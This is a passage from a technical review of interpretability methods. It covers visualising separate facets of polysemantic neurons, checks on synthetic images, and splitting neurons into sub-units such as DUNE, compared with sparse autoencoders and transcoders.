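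A simpler objective, $f(g(x)) + w^{\top}g(x)$, would reward any activation typical of the theme. Goh and colleagues report that it gave much worse images, and believe the gradient helps by filtering out activations that don't affect the neuron. For example, the neuron with input weights $(2, 2, 0)$ ignores its third input, which responds to blue sky. Suppose the probe's weights are $(1, 0, 1)$, because photographs of the theme usually include sky. Adding sky to an image changes the activations from $(3, 0, 0)$ to $(3, 0, 5)$. The simpler term rises from 3 to 8, so the optimisation adds sky. The contribution vector is $(6, 0, 0)$ with or without sky, so the term with the gradient stays at 6.

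The formula also shows a weakness in how the method chooses its comparison images. If $f$ is a plain weighted sum, the neuron's activation is the sum of the contributions $c_j$, and the whole objective becomes

$$\sum_j (1 + w_j)\,c_j$$

plus a constant. Take the neuron that adds 5 for a cat and 4 for a car. A probe trained to separate cats from ordinary photographs might give the cat unit a weight of 1 and the car unit a weight of 0. A cat alone then scores $2 \times 5 = 10$, but a cat with a car scores 14, so the mixed image still wins. A probe trained to separate cats from cars would give the car unit a negative weight. At $-2$, the mixed image scores only $10 - 4 = 6$. To separate two facets of one neuron, it is therefore safer to train the probe on one facet against the other. Real networks aren't plain sums, so the mixture may be weaker in practice, but the same pressure towards it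 exists.

People, not the algorithm, choose the facets in this method. Goh and colleagues used photographs from a collection of scenes for the architecture, indoor and nature facets, and combined two collections of portraits for the face facet. OpenAI's summary of the work also shows text and logo facets, and applies the same list to every neuron. If a neuron responds to something that isn't on the list, no image will show it. The method also returns a "face" image for a neuron that has no face facet, because the second term still pulls the image towards faces. Goh and colleagues chose the visualisation that best illustrated each neuron for the main figure, so the figure doesn't show how often the steering fails.

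A test that doesn't depend on any synthetic image shows that some of the text facets matter in practice. One neuron responds to waste containers, necklaces, and words such as "trash". Goh and colleagues printed "trash" eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing under 8% of the pixels, and a classifier built on CLIP then labelled 95.4% of them as waste containers.

The method could use discovered facets if the theme's images came from one cluster of the photographs that activate the neuron most strongly, with the other clusters as the comparison. The contribution vector can also improve the search for diverse images. Goh and colleagues got much better images when they used it in place of raw activations in the term that pushes a batch of images apart.

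### A direction for each cluster

O'Mahony and colleagues gave each cluster its own objective. From a sample of 130 images per ImageNet class, they took the 100 that activated each neuron most strongly and represented each image by a vector of 2,048 numbers, the average activation of each channel in a late layer. They sorted the images with their merge tree and k-means, removed the outliers, averaged the remaining vectors in each cluster, and scaled each average to unit length.

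The result is the cluster's concept vector. If $\mu_c$ is the average list for cluster $c$, then

$$v_c = \frac{\mu_c}{\lVert \mu_c \rVert}$$

and the optimisation maximises $v_c \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the synthetic image's own list of 2,048 numbers.

For neuron 35, which responds to apples and to sports scenes, an ordinary synthetic image was not interpretable. The image for the apple vector contained round shapes with a hollow where the stem would be, and the image for the sports vector contained large green areas like playing fields. The second image suggests that the facet has more to do with the pitch than with the sport, which the photographs alone did not show. Only 52 of the 100 images that activated the neuron most strongly were left after outliers were removed, so the two vectors describe about half of its strongest responses.

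The number of images for neuron 1, the underwater neuron, depends on the threshold. At a lower threshold, the tree gives two clusters, one of general underwater scenes such as coral and one of scuba divers. At a higher threshold they merge, and the method makes one vector and one image. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that concepts like these may vary continuously in the layer's activation space. If so, neither count is wrong, and it makes sense to show both levels. Other neurons split more clearly, including one that responds to peacocks and vans and another that responds to toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog.

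### What people made of the concept vectors

O'Mahony and colleagues also tested their concepts on eight people, three of whom were experts. To avoid choosing favourable cases, they used the first eight neurons in the layer and drew images at random from those with the largest projections on each concept vector. In four of the ten questions, participants had to find an intruder that belonged to a different concept vector, usually one from the same neuron. All eight answered these four questions correctly.

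The other six questions concerned the meaning of the concepts. Participants wrote their own labels in two of them and said whether they agreed with a given label in the other four. They agreed in 31 of 32 answers (97%). The one objection came from an expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy".

The test is small but gives a clear result for the natural images. It didn't include the synthetic images, so it doesn't show whether people would recognise an apple facet from its optimised image.

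O'Mahony and colleagues also found that a cluster's images lie much closer in angle to the concept vector than to the neuron's own direction. This is weaker evidence, because the concept vector is the average of those images' activations. Almost any image with many active channels will also lie at a wide angle to the neuron's direction, which has a 1 in one of 2,048 entries and zeros elsewhere.

### Why a concept vector is not the neuron

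Maximising $v_c \cdot \phi(x) = \sum_j v_{c,j}\,\phi_j(x)$ visualises a direction in the layer, and the original neuron contributes only one of the 2,048 terms in the sum. Suppose a layer has three units, the neuron of interest is the first, and the concept vector for apples is $(0.30, 0.67, 0.68)$. An image that activates the units at $(10, 5, 5)$ scores 9.75. An image at $(0, 10, 10)$ scores 13.5, so the optimisation favours it even though the neuron doesn't respond to it.

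The image for an apple vector therefore shows how the whole layer responds when the neuron responds to apples, including features that other neurons detect and that merely accompany apples in photographs. The image can still be useful, but its label should name the direction, not the neuron. Bağcı and colleagues call O'Mahony's decomposition "virtual" for the related reason that the network has no unit for each concept. They build sub-units that can serve as objectives.

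An interpretable image is also weak evidence that a direction is special. The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* reports that images for random directions in activation space often seem interpretable too, though less often than images for single neurons. A researcher could make images for the averages of random groups of the same 100 photographs and check whether the images for the real clusters are clearer.

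A compromise is to maximise $a(x) + \beta\, v_c \cdot \phi(x)$, which keeps the neuron's activation $a(x)$ in the objective and uses the concept vector $v_c$ only to choose among the neuron's facets. If $\beta$ is too large, the activation term has little effect.

Directions can also be learned by training instead of computed by averaging. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a ResNet-18 classifier and optimised images to maximise its individual features. For one feature, the image developed from noise to circles to the dimpled surface of a golf ball. This method has the same drawback, since such a feature belongs to the layer and may combine many neurons.

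### Matching a cluster's photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference photographs, rather than maximising activation. Activation maximisation often fills an image with copies of the same pattern, because every copy raises the activation. Matching distributions discourages this unless the photographs also contain many copies.

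The method compares each channel's values after sorting them. Suppose a channel has the values $(0.2, 3, 1)$ at three positions in the synthetic image, and the reference photograph has the values 0, 0.5 and 2 in ascending order. The smallest value gets the smallest target, and so on, so the targets are $(0, 2, 0.5)$. The loss is the average squared difference:

$$\frac{0.2^2 + 1^2 + 0.5^2}{3} = 0.43$$

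With several reference photographs, the method averages their sorted lists to make one target.

This averaging is a reason to cluster first. If the references for neuron 35 included equal numbers of apples and sports scenes, the target would be roughly half the usual apple activations together with half the usual grass activations, a combination no photograph has. When all the references come from one cluster, real images nearly match the target.

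For neurons inside the network, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by its relevance to the target neuron, which they calculate with layer-wise relevance propagation. Without this step, the image for a neuron that detects an animal's ear could be full of background, because the background in the photographs also produces activations. Synthesising an image for an inner neuron takes two to three minutes. The method has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, partly because sorting discards positions. Its objective also doesn't require the neuron to respond to the image.

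The table compares the ways of tying an image to a cluster.

| Method | What ties the image to the cluster | What the objective targets | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image (Nguyen and colleagues) | Only where the run begins | The neuron | The run drifts to another facet |
| Penalty for leaving the cluster | Distance from a target list of activations | The neuron, less the penalty | Drift if weak, irrelevant detail if strong |
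| Facet steering (Goh and colleagues) | A probe trained on example images | The neuron, weighted towards one theme | The theme may not be a facet of the neuron |
| Concept vector (O'Mahony and colleagues) | The cluster's average activations | A direction in the layer | The neuron may not respond to the image |
| Distribution matching (Görgün and colleagues) | The cluster's photographs as references | The photographs' activations | The image copies what the photographs share |

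### Three checks on a finished image

Since each method can fail without any visible sign, it is worth running three checks on every image before publishing it.

Each synthesised image should activate the original neuron about as strongly as the photographs in its cluster do. For the neuron that reaches 10 on dogs and 6 on mazes, a good image of a maze should reach about 6. An activation of 10 would be suspicious, because the image may contain parts of a dog. This check matters most for concept vectors and distribution matching, whose objectives don't target the neuron.

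Ji and colleagues require an activation above 99% of those on ordinary images, which is a reasonable minimum. There should also be an upper limit, since optimised images often activate neurons far more strongly than any photograph does. An image whose activation is far above its cluster's range may be activating the neuron in a way that no photograph does.

The image should also fall in its own cluster. The researcher passes it through the network, computes the same kind of vector that the clustering used, and finds the nearest cluster centre. If the image lies further from that centre than, say, 95% of the cluster's own photographs do, it belongs to no cluster. Repeating this for several runs per cluster gives a table of intended against obtained clusters. For a pepper neuron with three clusters and ten runs for each, it might look like this:

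| Intended cluster | Obtained: red | Obtained: green | Obtained: stuffed | Obtained: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red peppers | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green peppers | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Stuffed peppers | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this invented example, 18 of the 30 runs (60%) ended in the intended cluster, but the overall rate hides the fact that the method works for red and green peppers and never for stuffed ones. An image captioned "stuffed peppers" would show another red pepper. When nearly every run ends in the same column, the method is probably too weak to reach the other facets, or the neuron has only one facet.

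Checking that a synthesised image falls in its own cluster is circular if the objective and the clustering use the same activations, because an image that maximises a concept vector will usually pass when measured in the layer that supplied the vector. Contribution vectors from the previous layer, or an outside model such as DINOv2, give a more independent check. Outside models learned from photographs and may handle synthetic images badly, so they are better suited to comparing facets than to judging a single image.

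The result should also recur when the run starts from different random numbers. If ten out of ten runs succeed, the true success rate is at least 74% at the 95% confidence level, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. If five out of five succeed, the lower bound is only 55%. An impressive image from a method that usually fails should be reported with the failure rate.

Runs with different random seeds still share any peculiarity of the starting average photograph or the probe if they all use the same one. It is better to draw a new sample of photographs for each run, then repeat the clustering and the synthesis. The sample can matter a lot. When Gupta and Kumar ranked channels by polysemanticity using different numbers of each channel's strongest patches, the ranking from 40 patches had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the ranking from 50. Their result is for a score, not for images, but the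 images depend on the same kind of selection.

### Detail that comes from a generator

A generative model trained on photographs includes things that usually appear with its subject, so some of the detail in a realistic image may have nothing to do with the neuron. If the image for an apple facet shows an apple in a wooden bowl, the neuron may respond to bowls, or the model may rarely generate an apple without one.

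Covering parts of the synthesised image helps show which details the neuron responds to and which the generator added. If a patch over the bowl lowers the neuron's activation from 10 to 9.8, and a patch over the apple lowers it to 2, the generator probably added the bowl. The researcher can also repeat the run with a different generator, or with only a simple smoothness penalty, and see which details remain. If bowls also appear in the images for unrelated neurons, that is further evidence that the generator adds them.

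For their own images, which don't come from a generator, Görgün and colleagues use a method that takes less computation. They add up the gradients at each location during the optimisation and make the areas where the total is small transparent. This hides background that the optimisation barely changed. It would be less reliable with a generator, which can change a whole scene when only an apple needed to change.

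Ji and colleagues generate pictures from a cluster's description and use the neuron's response only to test them, so every detail in the pictures comes from the generator. They make many pictures from each description, starting from different random noise. Details that vary between pictures can't explain a consistently high activation, but details that the generator always adds can. These pictures illustrate a hypothesis about the cluster, so they shouldn't appear under the same heading as images optimised for the neuron.

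### How well people predict activations from the images

People usually make visualisations to understand a neuron, and two experiments measured whether they help. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a channel of GoogLeNet and asked which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. People were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered faster and more confidently with the natural photographs. Experts did no better than other people.

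When people saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and 65% with a synthetic image, so photographs still had the advantage. The drop is relevant to clustering because a neuron with several facets is hard to convey in one image of any kind.

That task may favour photographs, since the questions are also about photographs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim that synthetic images isolate the cause of a response. They covered part of a strongly activating photograph with a square patch in one of two places and asked which version activated the channel more.

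| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 68% |
| Natural photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture | 66–67% |

The synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives did. Showing five photographs with four synthetic images didn't help, although researchers commonly present the two together.

Both experiments used the visualisation method from *Feature Visualization*, and its images have since improved. Görgün and colleagues (2025) report a user study in which people found their images more understandable than those of earlier methods. Neither prediction experiment used one image per cluster. The 2021 study came closer, with nine synthetic images optimised to differ from one another, but it did not show them sorted into facets.

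A fair test of clustering would give one group of people a synthetic image for each facet, and another group the same number of photographs, one from each cluster. The questions for both groups should cover every facet, since the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly often come from only one. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence favours showing a few of the cluster's photographs beside each synthetic image.

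### Manipulated and unrepresentative visualisations

A synthetic image can activate a neuron strongly and still mislead us about what the neuron responds to in photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with networks designed to deceive. One is GoogLeNet with a small added circuit, which includes a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit's output unit passes on the activation of a feather detector when the input is a photograph, and of a doughnut detector when it is synthetic. Activation maximisation therefore draws a doughnut for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs. Doing this for the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

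They also made all 512 units of a ResNet-50 layer produce nearly identical images, with no change in accuracy. That method relies on the large gap between activations from photographs and those from optimised images, which is another reason to set an upper limit in the activation check.

The doughnut image would pass an activation check with only a lower limit, but it would fail the cluster check if the researcher used contribution vectors. Photographs activate the new unit through one intermediate unit and synthetic images through another, so the two sets of contribution vectors are at right angles. The table of intended and obtained clusters would list the doughnut under "none".

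Geirhos and colleagues consider such tampering unlikely in most settings, and their result for ordinary networks matters more. They visualised the class neurons of an unmodified GoogLeNet and compared each layer's activations on those images with its activations on photographs. If $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of one class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ the correlation between photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{syn}}$ the correlation between a class's photographs and its synthetic image, the score for a layer is

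$$s = \frac{r_{\text{syn}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means the network processes the synthetic image as it does a photograph of the class, and 0 means the processing is no more similar than it is for a photograph of something else. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these images don't explain how the network processes photographs, and recommended using the images to explore ideas, not to confirm them.

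The same score can test a facet, with clusters in place of classes. Suppose that in some layer the average correlation is 0.6 between photographs in the same cluster, 0.4 between photographs from different clusters, and 0.45 between the synthetic image and the photographs in its own cluster. The score is then 0.25. An image can score well in the neuron's own layer and badly in earlier ones, which would mean that it produces the right facet's activations there from earlier activations unlike those of the photographs. Distribution matching should score higher than activation maximisation, largely because it optimises for similar activations, so a high score is less informative in the layers it matched.

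## Splitting the neuron into one unit per cluster

The original neuron is a poor objective for visualising one facet because every facet raises its activation. A concept vector avoids this but replaces the neuron with a direction in the whole layer. Another option is to divide the neuron's incoming weights among several sub-units whose activations add up to the neuron's own. Activation maximisation can then target each sub-unit like any other unit. Clustering alone does not provide such a target. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, assign each new image to its nearest cluster but do not split the neuron.

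### Dividing a channel with class labels

Hesse and colleagues split convolutional channels in ResNet-50 using ImageNet's class labels. They call a channel relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's contribution to the class's score on at least 75% of the class's training images. They split a channel if it is relevant to two classes and counts as polysemantic by their 0.5 threshold.

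Suppose a neuron responds to cats and cars through three upstream units, which detect whiskers, wheels and shiny surfaces, with weights $(2, 2, 1)$. Hesse and colleagues would copy the neuron twice, delete the wheel weight from the cat copy, and delete the whisker weight from the car copy. Both copies keep the weight for shiny surfaces, which would count it twice. A residual channel therefore holds the shared weights alone, and the network subtracts its output. A cat photograph with upstream activations $(3, 0, 2)$ gives:

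| Unit | Weights | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | (2, 2, 1) | 8 |
| Cat sub-unit | (2, 0, 1) | 8 |
| Car sub-unit | (0, 2, 1) | 2 |
| Residual | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |

The total is $8 + 2 - 2 = 8$, so the rest of the network receives the same value as before.

Hesse and colleagues tested the method on all the channels they had identified as polysemantic in the last convolutional layer. On new images of one class, the matching sub-unit reached on average 114% of the original channel's activation, and the other sub-unit −9%. On images of the other class, the figures were 125% and −21%. A sub-unit can exceed the original because deleting weights also removes some negative contributions, which remain in the other sub-unit.

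The residual channel's activation was close to zero, but this test used only images of the two classes. If a channel had a third facet, its weights would probably count as shared, and both sub-units would respond to it. Hesse and colleagues suggest applying the method repeatedly to handle more than two concepts.

The method's reliance on labels is a bigger restriction. It can't separate red peppers from green ones, because ImageNet puts both in one class, and it can't identify a facet that has no class of its own, such as a texture. Hesse and colleagues expect the method to work better in later layers, where channels correspond more closely to classes.

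### How DUNE divides the weights

DUNE replaces the labels with clusters of contribution vectors. For each cluster, Bağcı and colleagues average the vectors, giving more weight to those that HDBSCAN assigns most confidently, and rescale the average to length 1. Entry $j$ of the result, $\tilde r_j^{(c)}$, measures how much upstream unit $j$ matters to cluster $c$. DUNE then divides the neuron's weight from each upstream unit, $W_j$, as follows:

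1. Find the smallest set $S$ of clusters whose entries clearly exceed those of all the other clusters:

$$\rho \cdot \min_{c \in S} |\tilde r_j^{(c)}| > \max_{c' \notin S} |\tilde r_j^{(c')}|$$

2. If there is such a set, share $W_j$ equally among its sub-units and give the others zero.
3. If there is none, share $W_j$ equally among all the sub-units.

The margin $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how much larger the leading clusters' entries must be than any other cluster's. At $\rho = 0.5$, they must be more than twice as large.

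In the cat-and-car example, a typical cat input $(3, 0, 2)$ has the contribution vector $(6, 0, 2)$, or about $(0.95, 0, 0.32)$ at length 1. A typical car input $(0, 3, 2)$ gives $(0, 0.95, 0.32)$. The whisker weight goes to the cat sub-unit and the wheel weight to the car sub-unit. Neither cluster leads on shiny surfaces, so each sub-unit gets half of that weight. The sub-units' weights are $(2, 0, 0.5)$ and $(0, 2, 0.5)$, and the cat input gives

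$$\text{cat: } 2\cdot 3 + 0\cdot 0 + 0.5\cdot 2 = 7, \qquad \text{car: } 0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 0 + 0.5\cdot 2 = 1$$

These add up to the original 8 without a residual channel, because DUNE divides shared weights instead of copying them.

With more than two clusters, some of them can share a weight. If three clusters have entries of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and $\rho = 0.5$, the first entry isn't far enough above the second for its cluster to get the whole weight. But the first two together are clearly above the third, so their clusters each get half. The neuron's constant $b$ is divided in proportion to each sub-unit's average share of the weights, which is one half for both the cat and the car sub-unit.

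The sum is exact for every input, since the weights and constants add up to the originals:

$$\sum_{c=1}^{K} \big(w^{(c)} \cdot q + b^{(c)}\big) = W \cdot q + b$$

Any division of the neuron, even a random one, would be exact, so exactness is not evidence that the clusters are real facets. The network also has to add the sub-units' outputs before its next non-linear step. If the outputs are 5 and −3, their sum is 2, but setting negative values to zero first would give 5.

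DUNE chooses $\rho$ separately for each neuron from 20 values, taking the one at which each sub-unit responds most to its own cluster compared with the others. This choice matters little in practice. In a test with about four sub-units per neuron, using the same $\rho$ for every neuron gave coherence scores between 61.9 and 64.5 for values from 0.05 to 0.95, while the automatic choice gave 62.7. Only $\rho = 1$, which assigns a weight to a cluster however small its lead over the others, scored much lower, at 50.1.

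### Optimising an image for a sub-unit

Only one of the two studies, by Hesse and colleagues, optimised images for its sub-units. It used an existing method, MACO, on channel 1660, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. The image for the whole channel mixed the two concepts, and the images for the sub-units separated them better. The clock image still contained faint cauliflower patterns, possibly because the sub-units share many weights. This single illustrated example doesn't show how often splitting produces a clean image.

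Bağcı and colleagues show the photographs, or for language models the text excerpts, that most activate each sub-unit, but no optimised images. Their sub-units could serve as objectives for optimising images, and the toy neuron shows why this should help. Adding a car's wheels to an image of a cat raises the original neuron's activation but leaves the cat sub-unit's unchanged, so optimising for the cat sub-unit would no longer favour adding wheels. Shiny surfaces still raise the cat sub-unit's activation a little, so the image could include some of the car's shine.

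A sub-unit's image may also fail to activate the original neuron. Suppose only the car sub-unit has a weight of −3 from a fourth upstream unit. An image could raise the cat sub-unit to 7 and the fourth upstream unit to 4, which would lower the car sub-unit from 1 to −11. The neuron's total would then be 7 − 11 = −4. The check on the original neuron's activation is therefore still necessary after splitting.

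### Results on DINOv2

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on the last layer of a DINOv2 model. They split its 768 neurons into about eight sub-units each and compared them with sparse autoencoders that had the same number of features, using four main measures:

- **Coherence** (C-Score) is the average cosine similarity among a unit's 100 strongest images in the original layer's representation, with more weight on the strongest, so 100 would mean identical representations.
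- **Predictability** (SIM@1) is the correlation, times 100, between a unit's activations on new images and those predicted from one concept. Vision-language models choose the concept and estimate how strongly each image shows it.
- **Accuracy** is the share of ImageNet images that the network classifies correctly after the method's reconstruction replaces the layer's activations.
- **Reconstruction** ($R^2$) is $1 - \sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2 / \sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2$, where $a_i$ is an original activation, $\hat a_i$ its reconstruction and $\bar a$ the average. An exact copy scores 100%.

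The table includes three types of sparse autoencoder and Semi-NMF, a method that writes activations as non-negative combinations of learned directions.

| Units | Coherence | Predictability | Accuracy | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit neurons | 36.2 | 10.49 | 84.3 | 100 |
| DUNE | 64.85 | 34.09 | 84.29 | 100 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.92 | 31.80 | 82.86 | 90.28 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.56 | 33.01 | 81.26 | 84.75 |
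| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.59 | 8.13 | 84.27 | 99.97 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.18 | 25.67 | 78.28 | 57.17 |

DUNE's sub-units are much more coherent than the unsplit neurons and somewhat more coherent than the best autoencoder's features. Its lead in predictability is small, and a correlation of 0.34 means one concept explains only about 12% of the variation in a typical sub-unit's activation.

Each measure suits some methods better than others. Accuracy and reconstruction favour DUNE, whose perfect scores follow from the arithmetic. The activation-based variants of DUNE showed that coherence favours directions averaged from the same layer's activations, and it also leaves out weaker responses. Predictability covers the whole range of activations, and DUNE's sub-units respond weakly to many images, so Bağcı and colleagues expected DUNE to do badly on it, but it scored highest.

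Three vision-language models also judged which of two units had the more coherent set of nine images. Semi-NMF's units won 78% of their comparisons, DUNE's 67% and the unsplit neurons 43%. Semi-NMF had the highest win rate but the lowest classification accuracy in the table.

How DUNE ranks against autoencoders depends on the network and the number of sub-units. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, splitting raised coherence from 9.9 to 32.7 but predictability only from 18.2 to 18.5. The Matching Pursuit autoencoder scored 33.0 on predictability. With four sub-units per neuron in DINOv2, DUNE's predictability was 28.6, below all four autoencoders in that comparison. With about 11 sub-units per neuron, it reached 36.2 and beat autoencoders with 16 features per neuron. DUNE's advantage in predictability therefore seems to depend on splitting each neuron into many sub-units.

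### Removing an object from captions

Because each sub-unit has its own activation, a researcher can change one facet without changing the others. Bağcı and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, using 2,955 pairs of a photograph and an object in it. They asked the model whether the object was present and estimated how much each sub-unit pushed the answer towards "Yes". They then suppressed the most influential sub-units and had the model write a caption.

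In the same intervention, whole neurons had removed the object from far fewer captions than DUNE's sub-units. A stronger intervention can raise their removal rate, so it is fairer to compare methods where they remove the object about equally often:

| Units suppressed | Captions without the object | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| DUNE sub-units | 54% | 67% |
| Matching Pursuit features | 53% | 60% |
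| BatchTopK features | 47% | 64% |
| Whole neurons | 55% | 41% |

DUNE does much better than whole neurons and somewhat better than the autoencoders. The rows for the autoencoders and whole neurons show the best combined result from 45 settings tried on the same photographs, so they probably overstate performance slightly. DUNE could also remove the object from 69% of captions, but then it kept only 56% of the others.

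Part of the autoencoders' disadvantage comes from their reconstruction error. When Bağcı and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the Archetypal autoencoder's reconstruction without suppressing anything, captions kept only 80% of the other objects, compared with 97% for DUNE.

Removing an object from a caption doesn't necessarily make the caption accurate. After Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the sub-units for trains, the model described a maroon-and-yellow train as a tractor on a gravel path, which counts as a success under the removal measure.

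### Mixed results in language models

Bağcı and colleagues also applied DUNE to two small language models. In layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, DUNE split each neuron into about 26 sub-units, and the autoencoder had a similar number of features.

| Units | AutoInterp | Intruder | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit neurons | 62.1 | 20.3 | 66.9 | 1.5 |
| DUNE | 75.9 | 20.8 | 69.5 | 8.3 |
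| BatchTopK autoencoder | 80.7 | 27.8 | 83.0 | 7.0 |

AutoInterp tests whether a written explanation of a unit predicts which new texts activate it, and Simulation tests whether the explanation predicts how strongly they do. In the Intruder test, a language model has to find the odd one out among five passages, four of which activate the unit. Random guessing would score 20, and DUNE's sub-units score only slightly higher. The Embedding test measures whether a separate text encoder can tell activating passages from others.

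The low scores are partly due to the tests' activation thresholds. The standard AutoInterp test counts any response above 1% of a unit's maximum as activating. This works well for autoencoder features, which are usually at zero, but DUNE's sub-units often respond weakly. Raising the threshold to 25% increased DUNE's AutoInterp score to 85.5, higher than any other method's at that threshold. With a 75% threshold, its Intruder score was 38.3, still below BatchTopK's 42.6. DUNE's sub-units are therefore easier to interpret from their strong responses than from their weak ones.

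DUNE left the model's predictions unchanged, while all the autoencoders altered them. However, DUNE ranked lower in other settings. In the other Gemma layer tested, three autoencoders scored higher than DUNE on Simulation. In Qwen3 0.6B, unsplit neurons did slightly better than DUNE's sub-units on the Embedding test.

### Costs and limits

Splitting the DINOv2 layer took 26 to 30 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or about two minutes per neuron. DUNE processed the neurons one after another, so a researcher interested in a few neurons could split only those. The splitting needs to be done only once. Running the split network took 436 milliseconds per batch of 256 images, compared with 374 for the original network, about 410 for most of the autoencoders and 1,083 for the Matching Pursuit autoencoder.

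DUNE works on linear layers and on convolutions that process one position at a time, but not yet on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions.

The sub-units are also dense, meaning that most have non-zero activations on any input, and some of these activations are negative. The DINOv2 layer has about eight sub-units per neuron, or some 6,100 in total, while most of the autoencoders had a target of about 20 active features at each position. To explain one output exactly, a researcher would have to account for thousands of small values, including negative activations of sub-units labelled "dog". DUNE also splits each neuron separately, so several neurons may each get a sub-unit for the same concept. Merging these duplicates would make the representation smaller but no longer exact.

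### Splitting neurons or replacing them

Sparse autoencoders learn features for a whole layer instead of dividing single neurons, which helps when no single neuron represents a concept clearly. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of GoogLeNet. The autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons and found curve detectors missing from the network's well-studied family of curve neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) finds that language models combine groups of neurons to represent concepts, and that the same neurons take part in several features.

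The difference is clearest for specific concepts. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with transcoders on 1,500 two-word phrases. Transcoders are related to sparse autoencoders, and they learn to imitate a layer's whole computation using a few active features. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. Splitting a neuron might help if the phrase is one of its facets, but not if many neurons each respond to it weakly.

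The argument for keeping neurons is that learned features may not correspond to anything stable in the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. The smallest transcoders had about 32,000 features each. About 9,800 of these reappeared in the second run, and 78% of those closely matched a single neuron. In the largest, with a million features, about 22,000 reappeared and 48% of those matched a neuron. Features that matched neurons also accounted for most of the similarity between the transcoder's computation and the original layer's.

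Arora, Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) by looking for circuits, small sets of units that together account for a behaviour. About 200 neurons were enough to explain almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs, which is about as few as the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. They also list drawbacks of autoencoders, such as unexplained reconstruction error and the splitting of one concept into several features.

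However, this evidence supports DUNE only indirectly. Arora and colleagues studied the hidden neurons inside each block, whereas Bağcı and colleagues split the outputs of the layer after those neurons. Circuits made from those outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits made from hidden neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations but harder to interpret across the full range, which is a reason to split them.

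*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits hidden neurons using only the model's weights. Its method, ROTATE, searches for directions close to a neuron's weight vector that affect a few words strongly and most words hardly at all. After finding one, it hides the words involved and searches again, for 50 searches in total. It uses no texts, so it can't miss a facet because a dataset lacks it. But the directions it finds reconstruct the weight vector only approximately, and the method needs a vocabulary, so it doesn't apply directly to image classifiers.

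To test the pieces, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write texts matching each piece's description. For 46% to 71% of the pieces, depending on the model and layer, these texts activated the neuron more than neutral texts did. For the autoencoder features most closely aligned with the same neuron, the figure was 33% to 49%. This doesn't show that autoencoder features are worse in general, because the autoencoders were trained to represent the layer rather than explain individual neurons.

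The choice therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to explain a neuron or a concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer respond, and none is dedicated to red. Transcoder features each combine a few neurons, and some are specific to red. Splitting the neurons could produce three separate "red" sub-units, each explaining part of what its neuron does, but someone studying how the model represents red would still have to find and combine all three.
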